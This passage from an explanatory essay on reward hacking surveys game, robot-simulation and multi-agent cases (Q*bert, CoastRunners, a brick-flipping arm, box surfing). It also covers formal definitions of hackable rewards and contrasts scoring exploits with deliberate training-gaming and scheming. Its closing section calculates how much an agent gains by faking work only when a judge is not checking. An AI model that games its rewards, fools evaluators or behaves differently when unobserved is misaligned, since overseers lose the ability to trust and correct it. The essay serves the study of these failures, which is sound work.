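Their method isn't gradient-based reinforcement learning like the Pong rule. It starts with one network, here with about 1.7 million parameters, and makes 798 copies with a little random noise added to every parameter. Each copy plays one game. The method then ranks the copies by score, keeps the best 50 and combines their noise into an update:

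θ_new = θ + σ · Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the network's parameters, εᵢ is the noise in the copy that ranked i-th, σ sets the size of the noise, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the best copies. If the procedure kept only the best three copies, their weights would be about 64%, 28% and 8%. The next round then begins. The procedure uses only each copy's total score, without determining which moves earned the points.

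In one of the resulting policies, the agent gathers some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill are enough to earn an extra one, so it can keep repeating this.

The agent could keep gaining points from this loop because the game awards so many for the kill and because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a death. They did this so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had ended each episode at the first lost life, as DQN's trainers did, the agent could have collected the points for one kill at most. Machado and colleagues recommend letting episodes continue after a lost life for fair comparison.

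Another policy completed the first level and then used ordinary joystick moves to hop from platform to platform in a seemingly random way. Instead of the game advancing to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and say they don't know what causes it. Without knowing the cause, it's hard to tell whether the game's faulty code was awarding points or the hops had somehow corrupted the score counter, which would be closer to reward tampering.

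The trick was also unreliable. The team tested the finished network in 30 games that differed only in a short random wait at the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average was 263,242, about what eight games of nearly a million each would give. The method's other two training runs on Q*bert averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The bug probably depends on timing. Machado and colleagues had mentioned the year before that perfectly timed actions can exploit a bug in Q*bert, and that varying the start of the game doesn't prevent it. If it is the same bug, sticky actions would have made it much harder to trigger.

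The agent that planned its deaths had stopped progressing through the game, but MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) reported that the deaths let it progress. The article also described both policies as underhanded tricks. The network's input was four small gray frames of the game, and nothing in them marked which points the programmers had meant to award, so the word "cheating" wrongly suggests that the agent broke a rule it knew about.

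In Breakout, the same method found a strategy resembling the best ones from reinforcement learning. The agent knocked a hole in one side of the brick wall and sent the ball through it to score many points quickly. The method selected all three policies by score. Only the Breakout policy also played the game as intended, and the method had no information about that difference.

### The boat race

CoastRunners, the game in which an agent's boat collected points instead of finishing its race, wasn't an Atari game, though the story is often told as if it were. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the experiment, which used Universe, the company's platform for training agents on ordinary computer programs. An agent in Universe saw the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements.

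The score reached the agent less directly than in ALE. Browser games store their scores in too many ways for one program to read them all from memory, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the number on the screen. The software then sent that number to the agent over a separate connection. OpenAI describes this method for browser games in general, and CoastRunners probably used it too.

Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the race and had included the game in an internal test of how well its systems could learn racing games.

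The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. That comparison is a little unfair if the human players were trying to win the race, but OpenAI also reports that the loop scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. This makes it a clearer scoring exploit than the loop in Bank Heist, which earned few points.

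The problem came from the game's design, which awarded points for the targets, and from the trainers' decision to use those points as a measure of racing. Nothing in the account suggests a bug. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, though they wrongly list the game among ALE's. They add that the layout also mattered, and think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles with different targets or no lagoon. Someone who had read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

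Reading a score from the screen introduced another source of error, since a misread digit would become a false reward. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) says that Universe was often unreliable because it detected the state of a game from the screen. Its successor, Gym Retro, extended ALE's approach to a larger set of games, but agents still found exploits. In a Sonic the Hedgehog game, one agent learned to slip through the walls of a level, move further right and get a higher score. This exploit relied on a flaw in the game's walls and could have worked even if the software read the score perfectly.

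### Later studies of game scores

People discovered these cases by watching the agent play. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to detect such behavior automatically. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, five of them Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Asteroids. A panel of experts agreed on a "true objective" for each environment, which for Atari was a measure of completing the game. Six detectors then checked for warning signs, such as a reward that rose while the true objective didn't. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled by hand, the detectors caught 81.7% of the real cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

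This is weak evidence about how often Atari agents exploit their score. For the remaining 13,091 episodes, the team counted an episode as reward hacking when at least three of the six detectors agreed, which they acknowledge is circular. Some detectors also respond to anything unusual. The reward tampering detector looks for odd statistical patterns in the rewards, and about a tenth of its own training data exceeds its threshold. Another detector flags scores far outside the normal range, so it could flag a legitimate discovery like the hole in the Breakout wall.

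Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 detailed accounts, most of them from the researchers involved. One shows why trainers use a game's score even when they can define success exactly. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, success means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for this would learn nothing. Trainers therefore reward agents with the game's points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Go programs don't have this problem, because one side wins every game of self-play, however badly both sides play.

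In other accounts in the collection, researchers wrote the rewards and rules themselves. In a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage the shields again. This loop is like the boat's, but here the researchers had chosen what to reward.

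Early experiments with the same battles, but without the extra rewards for damage, failed in a different way. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw the units leaving the area the agents controlled. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over the units and fought fairly well. The reward for winning was accurate, but the researchers' software let the built-in AI do the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flaw in the environment, but say they would have called it a flaw in the reward if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty.

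## How robot simulators computed reward

A physics simulator for robots only computes how bodies move. It doesn't supply a winner, as Go does, or points, as Atari games do, so researchers have to write the whole reward themselves, usually as a formula that takes in positions, speeds and forces.

### One step of a hopping robot

A physics simulator stores the exact position and velocity of every part of a robot. At each time step, MuJoCo, a simulator common in robotics research, computes accelerations from that state and the controller's commands, then advances the state by a small fraction of a second.

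Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documents a standard training task built on MuJoCo. The hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The policy receives 11 numbers that describe the hopper's height, angles and velocities. It outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque, or turning force, at the three joints. MuJoCo advances the body by 0.008 seconds, and the environment then computes

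reward = u + d / 0.008 − 0.001 · (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

Here d is how far the torso moved forward, in meters, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the policy's three outputs. The bonus u is 1 if the hopper is upright, meaning its torso is more than 0.7 meters high and within about 11 degrees of vertical.

If the torso moves forward 12 millimeters while the three outputs are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, the speed is 0.012 / 0.008 = 1.5 meters per second. The squares of the outputs add up to 0.98, so the penalty for effort is 0.00098, and the reward for the step is 1 + 1.5 − 0.00098, or about 2.499.

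An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. A hopper that stands still throughout collects a total reward of about 1,000, while one that lunges forward at 3 meters per second and falls after 50 steps collects about 200. Without the upright bonus, those totals would be 0 and 150, and lunging would score higher than standing. The effort term hardly matters by comparison, since even full torque at all three joints subtracts only 0.003 per step.

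No person judges the hopping, and the policy can only set three torques. Its input doesn't describe the training run or even how far the hopper has traveled.

### An exact calculation of a chosen formula

In Go, the program scores the board by the rules that define winning. The hopper's environment measures the torso's speed just as precisely, but the task's stated goal is to make hops that move forward, and the reward formula has no term for hops. A hopper that slid along at the same speed would earn the same reward. The Farama Foundation gives the goal of a related task, with a two-legged humanoid, as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. Speed and balance are easy to compute from the simulator's state, but someone would have to define "walking" before a program could score it.

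The software also has to compute the designers' formula correctly, and it hasn't always done so. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announced corrections to a set of robot tasks that had appeared in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of papers. Earlier versions gave the upright bonus on every step, even when the robot wasn't upright. Because a fall normally ends the episode, this added only about one point. A penalty for contact forces was always zero, and one robot's left foot had more than twice the friction of its right foot.

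The foundation says that correcting the bonus made learning faster, but it doesn't describe any agent that exploited these faults. The faults are still a reason to be cautious about calling a computed reward "exact", because a program can compute a reward millions of times without anyone noticing that a term is missing.

### Rewards for partial progress

When a reward is given only for finishing a task, random movements may never earn it, as with the amulet in NetHack. Robot arms have this problem with almost any task that involves picking up an object. Designers usually address it with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress along the way.

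Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a review of cases in which agents met the letter of a task but not its purpose, warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ that gives each situation a number, usually higher for situations nearer the goal. On a step from situation s to situation s′, the agent receives the extra reward

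F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount from the DQN formula. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each Φ in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the episode started and on nothing the agent did. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

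Suppose an arm has to pick up a brick, with Φ = 0.25 while it holds the brick, Φ = 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.99. Picking up the brick gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475. Each further step of holding it gives −0.0025, and dropping it gives −0.25. If the arm drops the brick on the step after picking it up, the discounted loss is 0.99 × 0.25, which exactly cancels the gain. An ordinary bonus of 0.25 for every step of holding the brick would keep adding up, as the points for targets did in the boat race.

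The guarantee covers only which policy is best. Training may still fail to find it.

### The arm that flipped a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The policy received the positions of the arm and the bricks and set the speeds of nine joints. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

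The reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked, 0.25 when the first brick was at least three centimeters above the table, and 0.125 when the fingertips were close to that brick. The arm learned nothing from the stacking reward alone. It slowly learned to grasp when the reward for lifting the brick was added, and learned this much faster with the reward for reaching it, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

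Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these rewards. In the best-known case, the arm flipped the brick over because the program computed the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm could raise that face by lifting the brick or, much more easily, by turning it upside down.

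In the original account, the behavior came from a mistake in the formula for one part of an unfinished reward. The simulator gave the correct position of the brick's bottom face. The final controller stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, although people often tell this story as if the arm had found a way to avoid stacking.

Another of their failures had a different cause. The arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would lose it the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. Under the published reward values, stacking the brick earns at least twice as much per step as holding it, so stacking was probably still the best policy. The arm seems to have got stuck because the first small changes away from holding the brick all lowered its reward, much as the agent in Bank Heist got stuck collecting small, steady rewards.

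Shaped rewards can also omit things that designers care about but haven't specified. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, a 2017 paper on hand manipulation, found that shaped rewards helped one of its two methods get started, but the resulting movements often looked unnatural. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the object moved the way a person would move it.

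Popov and colleagues also avoided shaping by starting each episode at a random point along a trained controller's path, so that the arm was often close to success. With these starts, the plain reward for stacking was enough, and all ten training runs succeeded within a million steps. Krakovna and colleagues discuss learning the reward from human feedback instead, but they note that a simulated hand trained this way learned to fool its human judges.

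### Creatures that fell over

Some of the strangest cases come from evolutionary methods, which keep and vary the candidates with the best total scores, as the method that played Q*bert did. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who use such methods. The collection is good evidence that these things happen but a poor guide to how often, because the anecdotes were picked as the best of 90 submissions.

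In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and controllers could both change. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some turning somersaults to travel further. The simulated physics was correct, since a tall object does pick up speed as it falls. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

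Peter Krcah later had similar trouble with two formulas for evolving creatures that jumped. He first scored creatures on the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The highest-scoring creatures were now heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell headfirst and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping.

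### Errors in the physics

In other cases the formula was reasonable, but the simulated world didn't behave as the designers assumed. Sims' simulator first used the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step Δt:

new position = position + velocity · Δt
new velocity = velocity + acceleration · Δt

The energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but under these two rules every step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω measures how fast the weight bounces. With steps of 0.01 seconds and ω = 2, or about one bounce every three seconds, the energy grows by 4% in a second. With ω = 20, it grows about fiftyfold in the same time.

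Fast movement therefore creates energy from nothing. Some of Sims' swimming creatures exploited this by twitching small body parts to swim at impossible speeds. A separate bug in the collision code threw creatures into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way.

Soft robots in a later simulator gained energy through a shortcut meant to save computation. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution produced robots with few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a large force. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping and changed how the simulator set its time step.

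Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment came closest to corrupting the score itself. He evolved software to control the brakes on a cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and controllers scored higher when they put less force on the aircraft and pilot. Some controllers produced a force too large to store, so the number rolled over to zero and they got a perfect score. The same kind of rollover had penalized good play in Asterix, but here it rewarded very bad landings. This was still a scoring exploit and not reward tampering, because the controllers didn't change the scoring program.

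Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the deeper problem in such cases is a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers assumed something false about the world where the task takes place. On this view, fixing the bug corrects one false assumption but leaves any others in place.

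### Hide-and-seek

Training agents against each other can also reveal that a simulator's physics is too permissive. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams played hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite.

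After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to stop at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter.

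Agents could ride boxes because the designers had defined movement as a force applied to the agent's own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. If an agent stood on a box while holding it, the box moved with the agent.

Box surfing is less clearly a scoring exploit than the flipped brick. The seekers did find the hiders, which is the aim of the game, and the simulator followed its rules. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, says only that its researchers hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies. Baker and colleagues do list box surfing among the unwanted behaviors they would like to prevent. They also saw hiders run away from the play area behind a shield of boxes. The reward included a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-meter square, ten times what a hider earned for one step spent hidden.

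The hiders eventually responded to box surfing by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. A robot that trains alone has no opponent with a reason to counter its tricks, so its designers have to spot them themselves.

### More capable agents under faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether better agents exploit a bad reward formula more, which individual cases can't show. The researchers trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards while tracking a separate "true" reward. The agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. None of these four simulated tasks involved a robot. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to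 10,000.

| Task | Fault in the measured reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
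| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks tended to score higher on the measured reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five, the change came suddenly at a certain network size. The count depends partly on what the team varied. For example, Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement appears harmless in the table, but when the team trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

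One of the sudden shifts happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. For example, if nine cars drive at 30 meters per second while a tenth waits on the ramp, the average speed is 27. If the tenth merges and all ten drive at 25, the average is 25. The reward is therefore higher when the tenth car waits forever, even though its commute never ends.

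In most of the cases, the measured and true rewards were positively correlated, even among the behaviors of fully trained agents, so a designer who checked that the two usually rose together could have approved a formula that later failed. Extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the sudden drops either.

However, the intended goals in the epidemic and insulin tasks are open to dispute. The larger networks in the insulin task lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but many doctors would call it an improvement. The traffic results are more convincing, since hardly anyone would want a car to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

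The team also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors did poorly on at least one of five tests, where its chance of rating a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In each network-size comparison, large and small networks received the same kind of input, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. None of it described the researchers or what they wanted. The larger networks were better at finding behavior that scored well, and that was enough to make the results worse when the reward formula was faulty.

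## How a scoring exploit differs from training-gaming

The cars that waited forever on a ramp, the boat that circled a lagoon and the Q*bert player that scored nearly a million points all earned high reward without doing what their designers wanted. An AI that understood its training and aimed at reward could behave the same way and get the same score. The two cases differ in how the behavior comes about, and that difference may not show until something about the evaluation changes.

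### How blind search finds an exploit

A search needs only variation and a score to find an exploit. Suppose a researcher evolves 100 game-playing programs that each score about 10 points. A random change to one of them triggers a fault in the game, and that program scores 12. The procedure keeps the 50 best programs and makes two copies of each, so two programs now have the change. If the copies are exact and the fault is reliable, the number of programs with the change grows to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 over the next five rounds, and after the seventh round all 100 have it.

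The procedure used only 100 numbers per round and did not record why one program scored 12. No person or program involved had to think about a trainer.

Real methods differ in the details. The Pong rule makes the actions that came before a point more likely, which has much the same effect inside a single network. In the evolution strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used on Q*bert, the top copy got only about 8% of the weight in each update. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that scores a million points through a bug gets no more weight than one that comes first by ten points. Finding the bug once therefore changes the network only slightly, and the network probably learns the exploit only if later copies happen to find it again.

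The results can look cunning. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class competition in a form of tic-tac-toe where players need five in a row on an infinite board. An evolved neural network won many games by immediately requesting a move extremely far away. The rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game. The network received only the board as input, so it had no information about its rivals' memory. It played this way because networks that moved far away had won more often.

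GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, produced some programs that met its scoring rules literally but didn't do their job. It scored each candidate repair by the number of tests it passed. When researchers tried it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

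Evolved agents can even depend on a habit of the researchers without representing the researchers, because the habit appears to them as a regularity in their input. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their lifetimes which items were food and which were poison. The experiment always presented food and poison in alternation, and the best networks ignored the items and just alternated between eating and not eating, until the team randomized the order.

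### Four points of comparison

| | Scoring exploit | Training-gaming |
|---|---|---|
| What must the agent know? | How to act in situations like those it has met | That it is in training, and roughly how its behavior turns into reward |
| Why does it act? | Similar actions scored well before | It expects to do well by the reward process, and wants that for itself or for what it brings |
| What does it do when the evaluator is absent? | Carries on, if the situation looks the same | May stop, because performing well may no longer pay |
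| What does it do when told that the scoring has changed? | Carries on until new rewards retrain it | Can change at once |

A training-gamer needs some grasp of the reward process, which Carlsmith breaks into steps. Something collects data on the agent's behavior, an evaluator turns the data into a reward, a computer stores the reward, and an update changes the network. The boat needed only a habit of turning at the right moments.

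Carlsmith calls a model a "training saint" if it pursues what training rewards without aiming at the reward process itself. A boat that wanted to hit targets would be a saint in this sense, even if its designers disliked the result, because they had rewarded it for hitting targets. Exploits and training-gaming can therefore occur separately. The boat exploited its score without gaming its training, and the imagined chess program that played for the sake of the +1 would be gaming its training without exploiting its score.

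A system that exploits its scoring and a training-gamer act for different reasons, even if both plan ahead. AlphaZero looks ahead through hundreds of lines of play, but its predictions stop at the end of the game. A training-gamer chooses its actions based on how it expects them to affect its training. Carlsmith imagines a person whose employer has connected their brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to improve their widget engineering. The person would rather compose music, so they make excellent widgets, hoping the machine will leave their love of music alone. He doubts that this strategy would work reliably for an AI, because training might keep changing the goals of a model that already performs well.

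An agent with an exploit has no reason to behave differently when the evaluator is absent. In the Pong rule, a reward of zero makes the whole update zero, so an agent with a disconnected score counter would keep its policy. The Q*bert network still triggered its bug in some of its 30 test games, although training had ended and the score no longer affected the network. If the score vanished from the screen, an Atari agent might play differently, but only because the pixels had changed.

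A schemer might behave very differently once training no longer threatens to modify it. Carlsmith reproduces a hypothetical example from earlier work in which a robot wants to reach place B. It goes to place A during training, because training would otherwise modify it, and goes to B once that threat has passed. An AI that values reward for its own sake is harder to predict. It might care about the reward it will actually receive, or about the reward it would receive if someone chose to score the episode. If it cares about the second, it would keep performing with no evaluator present, so steady performance doesn't rule out training-gaming.

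Telling the agent about a change in scoring distinguishes the two more clearly, at least for agents that can understand the message. Suppose a company announces that performance reviews will now consider only the color of the widgets, though customers want the same widgets as before. An engineer who cares about reviews will start painting widgets, while one who cares about the widgets themselves will carry on as before. The announcement has to be only about scoring, because if the company said that customers now wanted colorful widgets, both engineers would paint them.

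This test wouldn't work on an Atari agent. An announcement on the screen would be pixels unrelated to anything the agent had learned, and its policy would change only as new rewards altered its weights. Its failure to respond would fit the description of a scoring exploit, but would be poor evidence about its motives because it couldn't have understood the announcement.

### When one reward can be gamed against another

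Whether an exploit exists at all depends on the score, the intention and the behaviors available, and not on what the agent knows. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

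J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves one total and worsens the other. If J₁ is measured success and J₂ is intended success, training could make this switch even though it lowers intended success. The functions are "unhackable" if no such pair of policies exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms that earns more under it is never really worth less. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is really worth more.

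A reward that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on the values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

The harmless simplifications exist because the robot has only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem concerns agents that can choose actions at random, with any probabilities. When all such policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same total.

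A policy's total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the agent earns it, with later occasions discounted. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these frequencies in many directions. Suppose the measured reward is 1 for doing X, and the intended reward is 1 for doing X and 1 for doing Y. A policy change that adds one X and removes two Ys raises the measured total by 1 and lowers the intended total by 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a change always exists unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

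The theorem still holds when we consider only policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. It assumes nothing about how the environment works beyond basic conditions, such as a finite number of situations and at least two actions. Restricting an agent to a joystick can prevent it from tampering with the scorer, but doesn't fix an inexact score.

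Skalse and colleagues found that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. Any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls along that line, so two such rewards rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

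This makes "no divergence" a very strict condition for the claim about closed games. In chess, for example, AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for speed. Suppose its designers had also cared about speed, and a score that reflected this would have subtracted 0.01 per move. Policy A wins every game in 60 moves, while policy B wins 95% of its games and finishes every game in 40 moves.

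| | Measured success | Intended success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.00 | 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The measured reward ranks A higher, but the designers would have preferred B. The reward leaves out speed, so a fast win and a slow win earn the same amount, and this matters as soon as the agent can trade a little safety for a lot of speed. Go meets the strict condition when the designers only want wins under the stated rules, because measured and intended success are then the same function. If they want wins as human players would count them, even Go fails the condition. Atari points and the hopper's formula are further from meeting it.

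The condition may be stricter than necessary. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Because the definition treats the two rewards alike, it also counts behavior that would be very good by the designers' standards but score badly. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and it does no harm that such behavior is possible.

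*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a looser idea, that a measured reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy reaches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition, under which hacking occurs when the best policy under the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, a boat that circles a lagoon is hacking if the base policy is to race normally. In the chess example, policy A is hacking if the base policy is B, but not if the base policy is a weaker player that often loses.

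Simulated robots raise a further problem if they are meant to work in the real world, because the simulated physics may be wrong. Sims' swimming creatures scored well because of such an error, not because speed was a bad measure of swimming. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines such failures by analogy with Skalse and colleagues. Two models of the world are "exploitable" if some policy does better than another under one model and worse under the other. Any such case can be rewritten as one of hackable rewards, but the reverse isn't true. The guarantee for finite sets of policies doesn't carry over either, so limiting a robot to a short list of behaviors may not protect it from faulty physics. In Go, the program that runs the game defines its rules, so a simulator can't get them slightly wrong in the same way.

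### What a fact about the trainer is worth

None of these definitions covers what the agent knows. A hackable score gives an agent something to exploit, but it's a separate question whether knowing about the trainer would help the agent gain more from exploiting it.

Let K be a fact about the trainer or the training process, such as whether a person will check the agent's work. Let J(π, K) be the expected reward of policy π when the fact is K. The value of knowing K is

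V = E_K[max_π J(π, K)] − max_π E_K[J(π, K)]

where E_K is the average over the possible values of K. The left-hand term is the average reward of an agent that learns K and then picks the best policy for it. The right-hand term is the reward of the best single policy for an agent that never learns K. V can't be negative, because an agent that knows K can always ignore it.

This is the standard formula for the value of perfect information, applied here to a trainer. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a paper on health modeling, explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. In its example, a health policy is worth adopting if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes. Learning that the true number is 700 rather than 600 would have no value, because the decision would be the same.

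*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to AI agents. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that connect an agent's decisions to its payoff and to the facts that bear on them. Its concept of a "response incentive" identifies which changes in the environment would affect an optimal decision. If no change in K would affect the agent's best policy, knowing K doesn't help the agent.

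In Go, reward depends only on the moves and the rules, so J(π, K) is the same whatever the designers wanted and whenever the run ends. Both terms of the formula therefore equal max_π J(π), and V is 0.

In Atari, some facts about the trainers do affect reward. Clipping made a strike in Bowling worth less than carefully knocking down single pins, and a time cap changes how many points an agent can collect. But the trainers fixed these settings for the whole run. When K has only one possible value, averaging over K changes nothing, so V is again 0. The agent adapts to the setting through trial and error, much as the evolved networks adapted to the alternation of food and poison.

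The result would change if the setting varied between episodes. In the earlier example, clipping reduced an immediate gain of 100 points to 1 and left a slow gain worth about 9.6 unchanged. Suppose the trainers clipped rewards in a random half of the episodes and the agent couldn't tell which. It would do best by taking the immediate gain every time, for an average of 50.5. An agent that knew when clipping was on would take the slow gain in those episodes and average 54.8, so V would be 4.3 points.

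Time is a partial exception in real Atari training, because an agent could gain from knowing how many frames remain before the frame cap. But a policy with enough memory could work this out by counting frames, without representing the people who set the cap.

### A judge who checks half the work

The value becomes substantial when an evaluator checks only some of the agent's behavior. Suppose a judge checks a random half of an agent's tasks. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 when it does, whether or not it is checked. Faked work earns 1 if it goes unchecked and 0 if it is checked.

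An agent that can't tell when the judge is checking earns 0.6 on average by working honestly and 0.5 by always faking, and it can't improve on 0.6 by mixing the two. If it could tell, it would work honestly on the half of tasks that are checked and fake the rest. It would then earn 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 on average, which is 0.2 more per task.

The value depends on how often the judge checks:

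| Tasks checked | Best policy without knowing | Reward without knowing | Reward when knowing | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | Fake | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 40% | Either | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
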